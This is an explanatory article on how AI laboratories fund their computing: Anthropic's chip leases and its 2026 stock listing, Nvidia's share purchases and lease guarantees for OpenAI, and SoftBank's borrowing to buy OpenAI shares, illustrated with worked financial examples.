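
Anthropic also gets computing power through leases that other companies help to finance. It has five-year leases with the chipmaker Broadcom for equipment based on Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). The rent totals about $161.2bn before interest, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and Anthropic can end the leases only if the other side defaults.

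According to Augment, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone have been arranging about $36bn of debt for a separate company, which would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Anthropic's rent would repay the lenders. If Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders could rent or sell the chips to someone else, but old chips might fetch little.

Broadcom reportedly reduces that risk with a residual value guarantee, a promise to cover the shortfall if an asset is worth less than a set amount. If the lenders needed $10bn from the chips and could sell them for only $6bn, a full guarantee would require Broadcom to pay the missing $4bn. The guarantee makes the debt safer and so cheaper, and Anthropic gets the chips without selling more shares. Google also gains, because it can put more of its chips into use without first buying them for its own data centres.

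Guarantees of this kind could keep the computers running for a while after lenders had lost confidence in Anthropic, because the lenders would be relying partly on Broadcom. New capacity is more vulnerable to such a loss of confidence. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that some suppliers depend on outside financing and credit support, and might deliver late, charge more or not deliver at all if that support became unavailable.

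### One dollar round the loop

If Amazon buys a dollar of Anthropic's shares and Anthropic spends that dollar on Amazon's computers, Amazon records a dollar of cloud revenue. Amazon reported that its cloud business kept about 39 cents of each dollar of sales as operating profit in the third quarter of 2026. At that average margin, the shares in effect cost Amazon 61 cents. They cost more if Amazon could have sold the same computing to someone else, as is also true of Microsoft's credits.

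Anthropic uses some of the compute to serve customers and most of the rest for training and research. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took at most 27 cents of each dollar Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. In that period Anthropic earned about $1.82 for every dollar it spent on compute, though much of that income came from models trained earlier.

About 48% of the revenue, or 87 cents of the $1.82, came from customers who bought Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. In 2025 the fee was about 16 cents per dollar of sales, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). It may have risen. Anthropic's fees to sales partners grew by $2.7bn in the first half of 2026. That increase equals about 35 cents for each dollar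 of sales through the cloud companies, but some of it went to other partners. Based on these figures, the three cloud companies kept between 14 and 30 cents of the 87.

Critics have called these deals circular, according to Hindustan Times. The cloud companies get some of their money back twice, first as payment for computing and then as fees. But the $1.82 comes from Anthropic's customers, so the money in the loop is not just the investors' own.

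By the middle of 2026, much of the investors' money had not returned to them as payment for computing. Anthropic had used only $9.4bn of what it had raised, and it had a positive cash flow of $3.9bn in the first half of the year. In effect, customers were paying for the computers Anthropic was already using, and the investors' cash mainly let it commit to paying for future ones.

The largest numbers in the accounts involve no cash. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7bn for the first half of 2026, of which $72.4bn came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, according to Hindustan Times. If a note gives its holder the right to one share and the share's value rises from $20 to $60, Anthropic owes the holder something worth $40 more. Accounting rules treat that as a $40 loss, even though Anthropic pays nothing and the rise benefits its owners.

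Amazon booked $16.8bn of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter, according to Fortune. The Israeli newspaper Globes, in *דוחות אמזון מאכזבים; המניה נופלת במסחר המאוחר*, puts its second-quarter gain at about $53.4bn, mostly from Anthropic. A fall in Anthropic's market value could badly hurt Amazon's reported profit, whereas a fall in OpenAI's would largely not appear in Microsoft's accounts. Halving Anthropic's listing price would cut the value of Amazon's stake by about $80bn, almost three times Amazon's operating income in the third quarter. Amazon's managers would have to explain such a loss to shareholders, which gives them a reason to be careful about investing more after bad news.

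### The listing in November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The $83 price was above the planned range of $70 to $78, and investors had asked for almost seven times the 980m shares on offer, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. About $2bn of the $81.3bn that the public paid went to the founders, who sold some of their own shares. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports a valuation of about $1.5tn counting every share that options and other securities could create, or about $1.1tn counting only issued shares.

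Seven companies bought the other $26bn of shares in a private placement, a sale to chosen investors outside the public offering. Google and Nvidia bought $10bn each, AMD bought $2.5bn, and Microsoft, Broadcom, the memory maker Micron and the chip manufacturer TSMC together bought the remaining $3.5bn or so. Amazon did not take part. All seven buyers make or rent out something Anthropic needs for its computing.

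Google's $10bn came out of the $20bn it had already promised, so Google paid earlier but did not promise more. Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic* reports that the purchases by Google and Nvidia also depended on the public sale going ahead. Anthropic therefore could not have counted on the two suppliers' money to replace return-seeking public investors if those investors had refused to buy.

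At $83 a share, Amazon's stake was worth about $159bn and Google's about $147bn, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, which would make the stakes worth about $187bn and $172bn. Including its unconverted notes, Amazon's holding was worth about $289bn at the listing price, or 16 times the $18bn it had invested. Google's shares were worth more than four times the roughly $33bn it had paid. Its multiple was lower because it had invested most of the money in 2026, when Anthropic was already expensive.

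Neither company has turned these gains into cash. Both kept all their shares, and Amazon must hold its stake for six months to a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Even after that, Amazon might struggle to sell quickly, because a large sale could lower the price of its remaining shares.

### How much independence several suppliers bring

Anthropic presents its range of suppliers as a strength. It runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and it says in the prospectus that selling through three clouds helps it reach customers at a scale that would be hard to match alone. Unlike OpenAI under its original deal with Microsoft, Anthropic can go to Google if Amazon has no capacity, and each has reason to offer good terms to avoid losing the business to the other.

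In the same document, Anthropic discloses serious conflicts of interest with the cloud companies, which it describes as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". They can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, and they could favour their own models when deciding what to sell or who gets scarce computing power. Anthropic also concedes that moving its work to other providers would be slow and expensive. These warnings are not evidence that Amazon or Google has treated Anthropic unfairly, because they describe what could happen, and companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

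Tom's Hardware puts the total value of Anthropic's named computing deals at between $782bn and $807bn. Google's chips account for just over half of that, once the Broadcom leases and planned later purchases are included. Anthropic can leave its $120.5bn deal with SpaceXAI at 90 days' notice from early 2027, but it can leave its deals with Amazon, Google or Broadcom only if the supplier breaches or defaults. Having several suppliers therefore helps Anthropic more when it wants to add capacity than when it wants to cut back.

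Anthropic may have started to depend less on cloud providers for sales. Sales through them made up 11% of its revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026, but Clubic gives about 44% for the first nine months. That implies roughly 40% in the third quarter, though one quarter is too little to establish a trend.

Rivalry between Amazon and Google also offers little protection when both are short of money. Amazon's operations generated $168.3bn of cash in the year to September 2026, but it spent $42.4bn more than that on equipment, mainly because of AI. With that much cash coming in, it could still afford the $15bn it has promised Anthropic. Building the computers to fulfil a $110bn contract is a much larger burden, and Amazon would have to pay for many of them before Anthropic paid to use them.

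## Nvidia: investing in its customers and guaranteeing their leases

Nvidia designs the chips that much of the AI industry uses to train and run its models. Like Microsoft, Amazon and Google, it has bought shares in laboratories that need its products, but it sells most of its products to companies other than the laboratories. Hyperscalers bought $60.1bn of the $107.6bn of data-centre equipment it sold in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Money that Nvidia invests in a laboratory therefore often comes back through a cloud company that buys the chips and rents them to the laboratory.

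### Three forms of support for OpenAI

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a non-binding letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100bn in stages as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia (2025) still listed the 10-gigawatt partnership among its highlights that November. As with the later tranches of Amazon's investment in Anthropic, the money would have arrived only while OpenAI was expanding.

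The investment did not go ahead in that form. Nvidia instead bought $30bn of shares in the funding round that OpenAI closed in March 2026, about a quarter of the $122bn raised. *Nvidia's 2026 AI equity portfolio crosses $40B* (2026), which draws on a CNBC report, counts this as by far the largest stake Nvidia had agreed to that year. Nvidia probably paid in instalments, since the figures in its report for the quarter to July (Nvidia, 2026) imply that it added only $17.9bn, net, to its holdings in private companies between late January and late April.

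In August 2026 Nvidia guaranteed part of OpenAI's obligations on a data-centre campus in Ohio. It pays nothing under the guarantees unless OpenAI defaults.

| | Letter of intent | Share purchase | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2025 | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Most that Nvidia could pay | $100bn | $30bn | $105bn |
| When Nvidia pays | As OpenAI installs Nvidia systems | When it buys the shares | If OpenAI defaults and the site cannot earn enough without it |
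| What OpenAI gets | Cash | Cash | Leases it would struggle to get on its own credit |
| What Nvidia gets | Shares and chip sales | Shares | Exclusive supply of the campus, and chip sales |

OpenAI can spend cash from selling shares on anything, including salaries, but a guarantee only helps it take on a long commitment. Nvidia's shift from buying shares to guaranteeing leases therefore probably does more to speed up OpenAI's expansion than to help it survive a bad year.

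### How the Ohio guarantees work

SB Energy, a developer backed by SoftBank, is building the PORTS-Pike campus around a former uranium enrichment plant in southern Ohio. The company will own and operate the buildings, and OpenAI has agreed to rent them for 20 years. Nvidia's guarantees cover the first 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity, which SB Energy will complete in nine phases. Nvidia can choose to support about 3.8 gigawatts more.

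The guarantees are for what the industry calls land, power and shell, meaning the site, its electricity supply and the buildings without the computers. Lenders are wary of financing a 20-year project for a tenant without a credit rating. Nvidia says in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that it helps because the laboratories are growing faster than their finances and credit records can support.

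Each guarantee takes effect only when the lease on a finished data centre begins. Nvidia expects the first to start in its fiscal year 2029 (roughly calendar 2028). Until then, SB Energy and its lenders bear the risk of delays and rising costs, and Nvidia would owe nothing on a data centre that was never finished.

If OpenAI then stops paying or becomes insolvent, Nvidia can choose to take over the lease, require SB Energy to find another tenant, start a sale or let the lease end, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings*. Nvidia can also put off the decision for up to a year while covering the project's costs. Before SB Energy can claim a shortfall, it has to try to let the site at the same price and, if that fails, try to sell it.

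Under the formula in Nvidia's 17 August filing, quoted in Universal Asset Owners (2026), Nvidia pays the difference between a lease's guaranteed minimum value and what SB Energy recovers from a new lease or a sale. Nvidia's total payments across all the leases cannot exceed $105bn.

OpenAI has promised to repay anything Nvidia pays out. If OpenAI were insolvent and could pay its creditors only 10 cents on the dollar, Nvidia would recover $0.4bn of a $4bn payment. The promise is worth more if OpenAI is solvent and wants to abandon a site it no longer needs, because OpenAI would then have to cover the shortfall itself.

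The Next Web stresses that Nvidia is backing the value of the buildings, not the rent, whereas Nvidia describes its support as limited to "defined portions of lease and power payments" plus a residual value commitment. The difference is smaller than it looks, because a data centre's value to its owner comes mainly from the rent it can earn. A guaranteed minimum value therefore makes up for some of the rent that the tenant that replaces OpenAI does not pay.

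Nvidia's exposure should shrink as OpenAI pays its rent over the 20 years. A guarantee ends early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating or uses its contractual right to end the lease. The rating clause is good evidence that Nvidia is taking a risk ordinary lenders would not accept on the same terms, because Nvidia's support stops once OpenAI can borrow on its own credit.

If OpenAI ran out of money, however, most of the help would go to SB Energy and its lenders. Nvidia may choose to wait for up to a year while covering costs, which is the closest the contract comes to supporting a laboratory in trouble.

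### What Nvidia gets in return

The campus will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions. Nvidia estimates that each generation of its systems installed there could bring in $150bn to $200bn of revenue, and it expects OpenAI to replace the equipment several times over the 20 years. Nvidia also bought a $1.5bn stake in SB Energy, which it announced with the guarantees (Nvidia, 2026). It now holds shares in both the landlord, SB Energy, and the tenant, OpenAI, which already owned part of SB Energy.

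Nvidia could lose at most $105bn under the guarantees, the amount at which they are capped, but its expected loss is much lower. Suppose OpenAI has a one-in-five chance of defaulting and the shortfall would then average $40bn. The expected cost is $8bn. At a 75% gross margin, $150bn of sales would earn Nvidia about $112bn in gross profit. The guarantees would therefore be worth giving if even about 7% of those sales depended on them.

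The odds in that example are invented, and an early default could also mean that OpenAI never bought the chips. But the example shows why a supplier might prefer a guarantee to a share purchase. Nvidia puts up no cash at the start and may gain sales several times larger than its expected loss.

Some of those sales would come at the expense of Nvidia's competitors. Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* points out that the deal closes OpenAI's largest planned campus to the chipmakers AMD and Broadcom. When Nvidia wins a sale from AMD, OpenAI gets no more computing power than it would have had anyway, so this kind of support can benefit Nvidia without prolonging or speeding up the race.

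Nvidia's competitors AMD and Broadcom have also made deals with OpenAI. In October 2025 AMD agreed to supply six gigawatts of chips and gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy up to 160m AMD shares for a cent each as OpenAI installs the chips and AMD's share price reaches set targets. The warrants work like a discount that AMD pays in its own shares. In the same month Broadcom agreed to build 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI would design. Broadcom's reported guarantee on the chips it leases to Anthropic resembles Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio.

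### When an investment pays for itself in chip sales

A supplier can profit from a stake that loses money. Suppose Nvidia invests $1bn in a customer that spends all of it on Nvidia's chips. Let m be Nvidia's gross margin, the share of each sale left after the cost of making the product, and let a be the share of the resulting sales that are additional. Nvidia earns an extra gross profit of a × m × $1bn. To break even, the stake itself has to return only the following fraction of its cost, in today's money:

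1 − am

Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the October quarter. The company expects it to fall to between 71% and 72% in the next quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). That drop would raise the break-even point only slightly.

| Share of the sales that is additional | Return needed at a 75% margin | Return needed at a 71.5% margin |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25% of cost | 28.5% of cost |
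| Half | 62.5% of cost | 64% of cost |
| None | 100% of cost | 100% of cost |

In the earlier example, a $10bn stake was worth about $7.0bn to an investor that required a 15% return. A chipmaker with a 75% margin could accept that shortfall of about $3bn if the investment led to $4bn of sales, or 40% of the amount invested, that it would not otherwise have made.

The formula can overstate the benefit to Nvidia, because laboratories also pay for salaries, electricity and other companies' products. If only 60 cents of each invested dollar reached Nvidia, the stake would have to return 55% of its cost even if every sale were additional. The formula can also understate the benefit. If Nvidia's $1bn led lenders to provide another $1bn, and the customer spent both sums on Nvidia chips it could not otherwise have bought, Nvidia would earn $1.5bn of extra gross profit and come out ahead even if its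 shares in the customer became worthless.

### What a chip shortage implies

During a shortage, a is probably close to zero. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, the chips that go to a laboratory it has funded would otherwise have gone to someone else. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in November 2025 that cloud companies' GPUs, Nvidia's main type of AI chip, were "sold out". The following August, Nvidia reported that it still faced some supply constraints.

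The investment would then have to justify its full cost through its returns alone, as it would for a return-seeking fund. Nvidia may well have thought it would. It recorded $23.7bn of net gains on shares in the first half of its fiscal year, compared with $2.1bn a year earlier. Some of these gains were unrealised, but they suggest that Nvidia did not need additional sales to justify many of its stakes.

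Nvidia argues that the laboratories and smaller cloud companies have plenty of demand for its chips but lack sites, power and affordable credit. That would not raise *a* much while chips are scarce, because helping OpenAI to open a data centre would mainly change which customer got the chips. The argument is stronger if chips are more plentiful by the time the Ohio campus opens, from 2028.

Nvidia is preparing to make far more chips. Its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119bn in April 2026 to $279bn in July and $390bn in October, and $203bn of the latest total falls in its next fiscal year. If demand then fell short, Nvidia would still have to pay for many of those parts. Almost the whole price of an extra sale would therefore be profit, so m in the formula would be close to 100%, and the value of a might be too. Nvidia could then earn almost nothing on the stake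 and still be better off than if the chips had gone unsold.

A fall in demand would therefore give Nvidia a stronger reason to fund its customers. Lucent and other telecom equipment makers had a similar incentive around 2000. But Nvidia would also have less money to do so, because its income depends on the same demand. It held about $57bn of cash and marketable debt securities in July, far less than its purchase commitments.

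### Shares, guarantees and cloud contracts

Nvidia spent $58.1bn on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, up from $4.95bn in the same period a year earlier, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). It spent slightly more, $61.2bn, buying back its own shares. The AI laboratories received only part of the $58.1bn, which includes stakes in data-centre finance companies and other private businesses. The total excludes the $10bn that Nvidia invested in Anthropic when that company listed in November.

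By the end of July, Nvidia held shares worth $99bn and had agreed to buy another $25bn. Its guarantees reached $118bn in October, including the $105bn for Ohio. Guarantees other than those for Ohio rose sharply, from the $3.5bn Nvidia reported in July to about $13bn. The $3.5bn covered data-centre leases for smaller cloud companies.

Nvidia had also promised about $32bn to smaller cloud companies, often called neoclouds, which rent out computing power. It described the main arrangement in its July report, when the commitments stood at $36bn. A neocloud buys Nvidia systems, and Nvidia agrees to rent computing power from it, usually for six years. The neocloud can take capacity back if another customer offers a better price, which reduces what Nvidia owes, but Nvidia keeps paying for any capacity that nobody else wants.

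This gives the neocloud a minimum income to show its lenders. Nvidia says the arrangement lets these companies install "incremental" equipment, which amounts to claiming that a is above zero. The claim is more convincing for a small company that cannot borrow than for a large one that could have bought the chips anyway, but Nvidia has not published the figures needed to test it.

Some deals also give Nvidia the right to buy shares in the customer. In May 2026 it signed a $3.4bn cloud contract with IREN, a neocloud, that came with warrants to buy up to 30m IREN shares at $70 each. The CNBC-based account puts the warrants at about $2.1bn, but that is what Nvidia would pay to exercise them, and their market value may be much lower. In the quarter to July, Nvidia received a group of warrants on listed companies that it valued at $824m, although exercising them would have cost about $4.8bn.

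Nvidia also has preliminary agreements with six financial firms, including Apollo, Blackstone and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500bn for AI infrastructure over time. The firms would decide on each loan themselves, but Nvidia might guarantee part of the equipment's resale value on some projects. Its guarantees could therefore grow well beyond $118bn, and they would not be counted among its share purchases.

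### Is the money going in a circle?

The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, criticised circular financing in its June 2026 annual report (Fortune, 2026). It warned that disappointing returns could cause lenders and investors to pull back suddenly. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that a cynic could accuse Nvidia of "generating their own demand".

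Nvidia denies that the Ohio deal is circular financing, saying that "OpenAI will pay the lease". The contract requires OpenAI to pay, but the guarantees matter most if it doesn't. According to The Next Web, OpenAI says it will pay the rent from growing revenue and money it raises. Some of the money it has already raised came from Nvidia, and at its current rate of spending, OpenAI will probably need more from investors before revenue alone can cover the rent.

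Nvidia's share purchases cannot explain most of its sales. It spent $58.1bn on shares over nine months in which its revenue was about $294bn, so even if all that money had come back as chip orders, those orders would have been about a fifth of revenue. The true proportion is probably much lower. But this calculation leaves out guarantees, which could help Nvidia sell $150bn of equipment in Ohio without investing in the customer.

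Nvidia's other defence is that it could find another tenant for the campus, because so many companies use its systems. This is plausible if only OpenAI fails, perhaps because a competitor has taken its customers and needs the space, but much less so if demand for AI falls generally. Nvidia would also have to waive its exclusive rights before a tenant could install Google's or AMD's chips.

In a general downturn, Nvidia would lose chip sales, its shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and SB Energy would fall in value, and it would face claims under its guarantees. Kisner called the company "double exposed" because of its sales and shareholdings, not counting the guarantees.

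### What the Federal Reserve found

The Fed examined these arrangements in its Financial Stability Report of 13 November 2026. It estimated that seven large technology companies had more than $3tn in off-balance-sheet obligations in the second quarter of the year, according to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026). The same companies had less than $1tn of ordinary debt. Nvidia signed the Ohio guarantees in August, so the estimate probably leaves them out. Nvidia's guarantees together would equal only about 4% of the Fed's off-balance-sheet estimate.

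The $3tn is the most the companies might have to pay, and much of it would come due only after many years. A $1bn lease payment due in 15 years is worth about $480m today at an interest rate of 5%. Fed governor Michael Barr said companies generally report these obligations without such a discount, which complicates comparison with their debt, as Asianet Newsable noted.

Barr also said that a significant share of the obligations comes from deals in which companies with strong credit support the projects of weaker ones. According to the speech that Richter quotes, borrowing costs for the weaker companies have risen significantly in recent months. If those costs keep rising, laboratories and neoclouds will have more reason to ask for guarantees, and each guarantee will expose the supplier to a riskier customer.

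The Fed found that companies had issued $680bn of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, as Schroeder reports. Such borrowing made up nearly a third of new investment-grade debt from non-financial companies, up from less than 6% three years earlier. The Fed also warned that the largest companies' exposure to a downturn might be "substantially larger" than their balance sheets showed.

The Ohio guarantees look affordable for Nvidia while business is good. Its net income was $65.3bn in the October quarter, so the full $105bn equals about five months of profit at that rate. But a default large enough to require the full payment would probably come when profits were much lower.

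### Shareholders and the new chief executive

In late July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of about $250bn for the whole Ohio campus. Nvidia's shares fell by about 4.5% during the day as investors worried about circular financing, according to Fortune (2026). An investment manager quoted in The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter* said the reports had cut the company's market value by roughly $250bn. He added that the yearly cost of insuring Nvidia's debt against default had risen from 0.40% to 0.82% of the amount insured.

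Nvidia's market value fell by as much as the entire proposed guarantee. The guarantee alone would explain a loss that large only if shareholders were certain that Nvidia would have to pay all of it, so they probably also took the news as a sign that OpenAI could not finance its plans without help, and lowered their forecasts for Nvidia's sales.

Three weeks later Nvidia signed for less than half the amount, mostly because the deal covered only about half the campus. Nvidia kept its option to support the other half. Its commitment per gigawatt of computing capacity also fell, from about $31bn to about $25bn. The fall in the shares may have made Nvidia more cautious, but the talks were still going on in July and the terms might have changed anyway.

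Huang, who had led Nvidia's push into these deals, resigned on 12 November 2026 over personal conduct that was inconsistent with the company's code. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. On a call with analysts five days later, she called returning money to shareholders a "super top priority" and said Nvidia intended to spend the remaining $227.3bn of its share buyback allowance by the end of fiscal 2028. That would leave less cash for stakes in customers.

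Kress did not rule out more support, however. She called helping Nvidia's suppliers to expand "a very great use of our capital". She said Nvidia was also willing to help finance data centres for selected customers, but that deciding whether these were the right investments took "a lot of work". Nvidia would look closely at the customer's strength and plans before agreeing.

Kisner expects Kress to continue Huang's approach with slightly more caution. She was closely involved in it, and The State of AI notes that she signed the August filing on the Ohio guarantees. Huang's departure is a poor test of whether Nvidia's managers are held accountable for bad investments, because he left over his conduct while the company was still reporting gains on its shareholdings.

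## SoftBank: one borrowed bet on OpenAI

SoftBank is a holding company whose main assets are shares in other companies, and it borrows against some of those shares to buy more. By October 2026 it had paid $64.6bn for about 13% of OpenAI. Microsoft had paid less than a fifth as much for a stake nearly twice the size, because it invested when OpenAI was small.

### Buying 13% of OpenAI

SoftBank bought its first OpenAI shares in September 2024 and had spent $2.2bn by the following March. It then agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40bn that valued OpenAI at $300bn, according to CNA's *SoftBank profit more than doubles to $16.6 billion on OpenAI gains*. In October 2025 it joined other investors in buying $6.6bn of shares from OpenAI's employees at a $500bn valuation. It spent $32.4bn on OpenAI in the year to March 2026.

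The first of these agreements let SoftBank pay for some of its shares later, at a price fixed in advance. As OpenAI's valuation rose, the right to buy at that price became valuable. By September 2025 SoftBank had recorded a gain of ¥1.18tn (about $7.8bn) on that right, as SoftBank Group's *Q1 FY2026 Earnings Results* (2026) shows.

In February 2026 SoftBank promised OpenAI another $30bn, which it paid in three equal instalments in April, July and October. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* gives OpenAI's valuation as $730bn before the new money, more than twice what it was a year earlier.

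SoftBank valued its OpenAI stake at $99.6bn in its November 2026 results. That figure covers only the $54.6bn SoftBank had paid by 30 September, so comparing it with the full $64.6bn is misleading. Adding the October instalment at cost gives about $109.6bn. *SoftBank Quartalszahlen* (2026) reports that SoftBank has not changed its valuation of OpenAI since March, and $109.6bn is indeed close to 13% of the $852bn at which OpenAI closed its March round.

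At the $1.25tn valuation OpenAI was seeking in November, SoftBank's stake would be worth about $160bn. SoftBank could not easily sell at that price, because OpenAI is not publicly traded.

### What SoftBank sold and borrowed

SoftBank paid for its early purchases partly by selling liquid shares. It raised $12.73bn from its holding in the phone company T-Mobile US between June and December 2025, according to Sowa's *Zakład "va banque" ze sporym zyskiem. Ponad 1,5 miliarda z inwestycji*. In October it sold its entire stake in Nvidia for $5.83bn and said it would put some of the money into OpenAI, as Adnkronos' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025) reported. Together, the sales equal a little over half of the $34.6bn that SoftBank had invested in OpenAI by then, though some of the proceeds went elsewhere.

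In March 2026 SoftBank arranged a $40bn bridge loan to pay for its next $30bn investment in OpenAI. A bridge loan covers a purchase until the borrower finds longer-term funding. This one was unsecured and due within a year. SoftBank drew $30bn, repaid the last $25.9bn in September and cancelled the rest, according to Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026).

SoftBank repaid the bridge loan largely with other borrowing. In the same quarter it took out an $11.9bn two-year loan from about 20 banks and a $10bn loan tied to OpenAI's value, and sold $18bn of bonds. Over six months the group's interest-bearing debt, including its Japanese phone business's, rose by ¥7.9tn to ¥32.6tn, or about $205bn.

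| | Bridge loan | OpenAI-linked loan | Arm loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | $40bn, of which $30bn drawn | $10bn | $25bn |
| Security | None | Cash account and SoftBank's guarantee | Shares in the chip designer Arm |
| What can force early repayment | Not reported | A large fall in OpenAI's preferred shares | A large fall in Arm's shares |
| Due | March 2027, repaid early | August 2028 | September 2028 |

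The Arm loan is a margin loan, which is secured on shares and can require more cash or early repayment if their price falls. SoftBank has increased it in stages from $13.5bn to $25bn. Lenders can take the Arm shares if SoftBank's borrowing subsidiary does not pay, but they have no claim on the parent company.

S&P rates SoftBank's credit BB+, one step below investment grade, which makes its bonds junk. By September 2026, SoftBank had sold nearly $15bn of notes that year, more than any other junk-rated company (Business Today, 2026). A ten-year dollar bond sold in April pays 8.5% a year, the highest rate it has offered on such a bond (The Paypers, 2026). The yield on its dollar bond due in 2031, meaning a buyer's return at the current price, rose from 6.7% in January to 8.2% in September, partly because US government bond yields rose.

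If SoftBank borrows $10bn at 8.2% a year to buy a stake, the stake must be worth $14.8bn after five years to cover the debt and interest. The hypothetical stake that pays $14bn in five years would therefore lose SoftBank money.

### Why banks wanted a guarantee

SoftBank first asked to borrow $10bn against its OpenAI shares in April 2026, at an interest rate of about 7.9%. In May, after several lenders objected to pricing a loan against an unlisted company, it cut the request to as little as $6bn (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*), but the smaller loan also stalled.

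The lenders have reason to be cautious. A bank that lends against Arm shares can see their price every day and sell them if it falls too far. OpenAI's shares have no daily price, so a lender might discover a fall only when OpenAI next raised money, and would then have to find a private buyer when few people wanted the shares.

In July SoftBank offered to guarantee the debt itself. If lenders were owed $10bn and could sell the OpenAI shares for only $4bn, the guarantee would let them make SoftBank pay the other $6bn from its other assets, rather than lose it. Mint reports that SoftBank signed a two-year, $10bn loan in August, arranged by Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Mizuho, Sumitomo Mitsui and the investment firm Apollo.

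The loan's formal collateral is the borrower's cash account. SoftBank did not formally pledge its OpenAI shares, as Singh (2026) points out in *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*, although Mint describes the loan as backed by the stake. A significant fall in the value of OpenAI's preferred shares can still oblige SoftBank to add cash or repay early. The banks were in effect willing to lend to SoftBank but not against OpenAI alone, only months after investors put $122bn into OpenAI's shares.

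### How far OpenAI would have to fall

Loan-to-value is a company's net debt (debt minus cash) divided by the value of what it owns. SoftBank's policy is to keep the ratio below 25% in normal times and below 35% even in an emergency, according to SoftBank Group (2025). The company reported 15.9% at the end of September 2026.

S&P also watches this ratio. In March 2026 it lowered its outlook on SoftBank's rating to negative because of the planned $30bn investment, and called OpenAI one of SoftBank's holdings "with the weakest credit quality". A Bloomberg Intelligence analyst quoted in NDTV Profit's *SoftBank's $30 Billion OpenAI Bet Spurs S&P Credit Outlook Cut* said SoftBank could defend the rating by selling assets to bring its adjusted ratio below 35%. Exceeding 35% could lead to a downgrade and make new borrowing more expensive, but it would not be a default.

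Let V be the value of all SoftBank's holdings, D its net debt and O its OpenAI stake. If OpenAI loses a fraction x of its value, the holdings are worth V − xO. The ratio reaches 35% when D ÷ (V − xO) = 0.35, which gives:

x = (V − D/0.35) / O

SoftBank Group's *Net Asset Value per Share* (2026) gives holdings of ¥83.1tn and net debt of ¥10.8tn at the end of June, so net debt was 13% of holdings. The OpenAI stake was then worth $89.6bn, or ¥14.6tn. If it became worthless and nothing else changed, the ratio would rise only to about 16%.

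The September ratio of 15.9% leads to the same conclusion. Losing the whole OpenAI stake would push the ratio above 35% only if the stake made up more than 55% of SoftBank's holdings. In June it made up about 18%.

The calculation depends heavily on what counts as debt. SoftBank subtracts loans secured on its shares in Arm and two phone companies from both its holdings and its debt, which lowers the ratio. It also treats half of some long-dated bonds as equity. S&P makes its own adjustments and probably counts more of this borrowing. The Bloomberg Intelligence comment implies that S&P's ratio was already near or above 35% in March, when SoftBank reported 17.0%. For a company exactly at the limit, x is zero, so any fall in OpenAI's value would breach the limit.

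SoftBank's low ratio also depends on Arm, of which it owns about 90%. Arm's shares more than tripled in the first half of 2026, from about $109 to $355, then fell to $275 by early August. The table shows what would happen if they returned to $109, with everything else as it was in June.

| Case | Holdings | Net debt | Loan-to-value | Fall in OpenAI that would reach 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank's count, June 2026 | ¥83.1tn | ¥10.8tn | 13% | 359% |
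| Share-backed loans added to both sides | ¥87.8tn | ¥15.5tn | 18% | 299% |
| SoftBank's count, Arm at $109 | ¥46.4tn | ¥10.8tn | 23% | 106% |
| Share-backed loans added, Arm at $109 | ¥51.1tn | ¥15.5tn | 30% | 47% |

A fall in OpenAI's value would therefore threaten SoftBank's rating mainly if Arm's shares fell too. That is plausible, since investors value both companies partly on their hopes for AI. SoftBank would reach its own 25% limit sooner. With Arm at $109, it would reach that limit if OpenAI's value fell 22%, even by SoftBank's more favourable calculation.

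### Investor and landlord

SoftBank also builds data centres for OpenAI. It announced the $500bn Stargate project in January 2025 with OpenAI, Oracle and MGX. SoftBank took responsibility for financing and OpenAI for operations, and Son became chairman. SoftBank has since bought DigitalBridge, which manages investments in data centres and networks, for $3.1bn. It also discussed buying the data-centre operator Switch for around $50bn but halted the talks, as The Business Times' *SoftBank swings to profit on valuation boost from OpenAI bet* reported.

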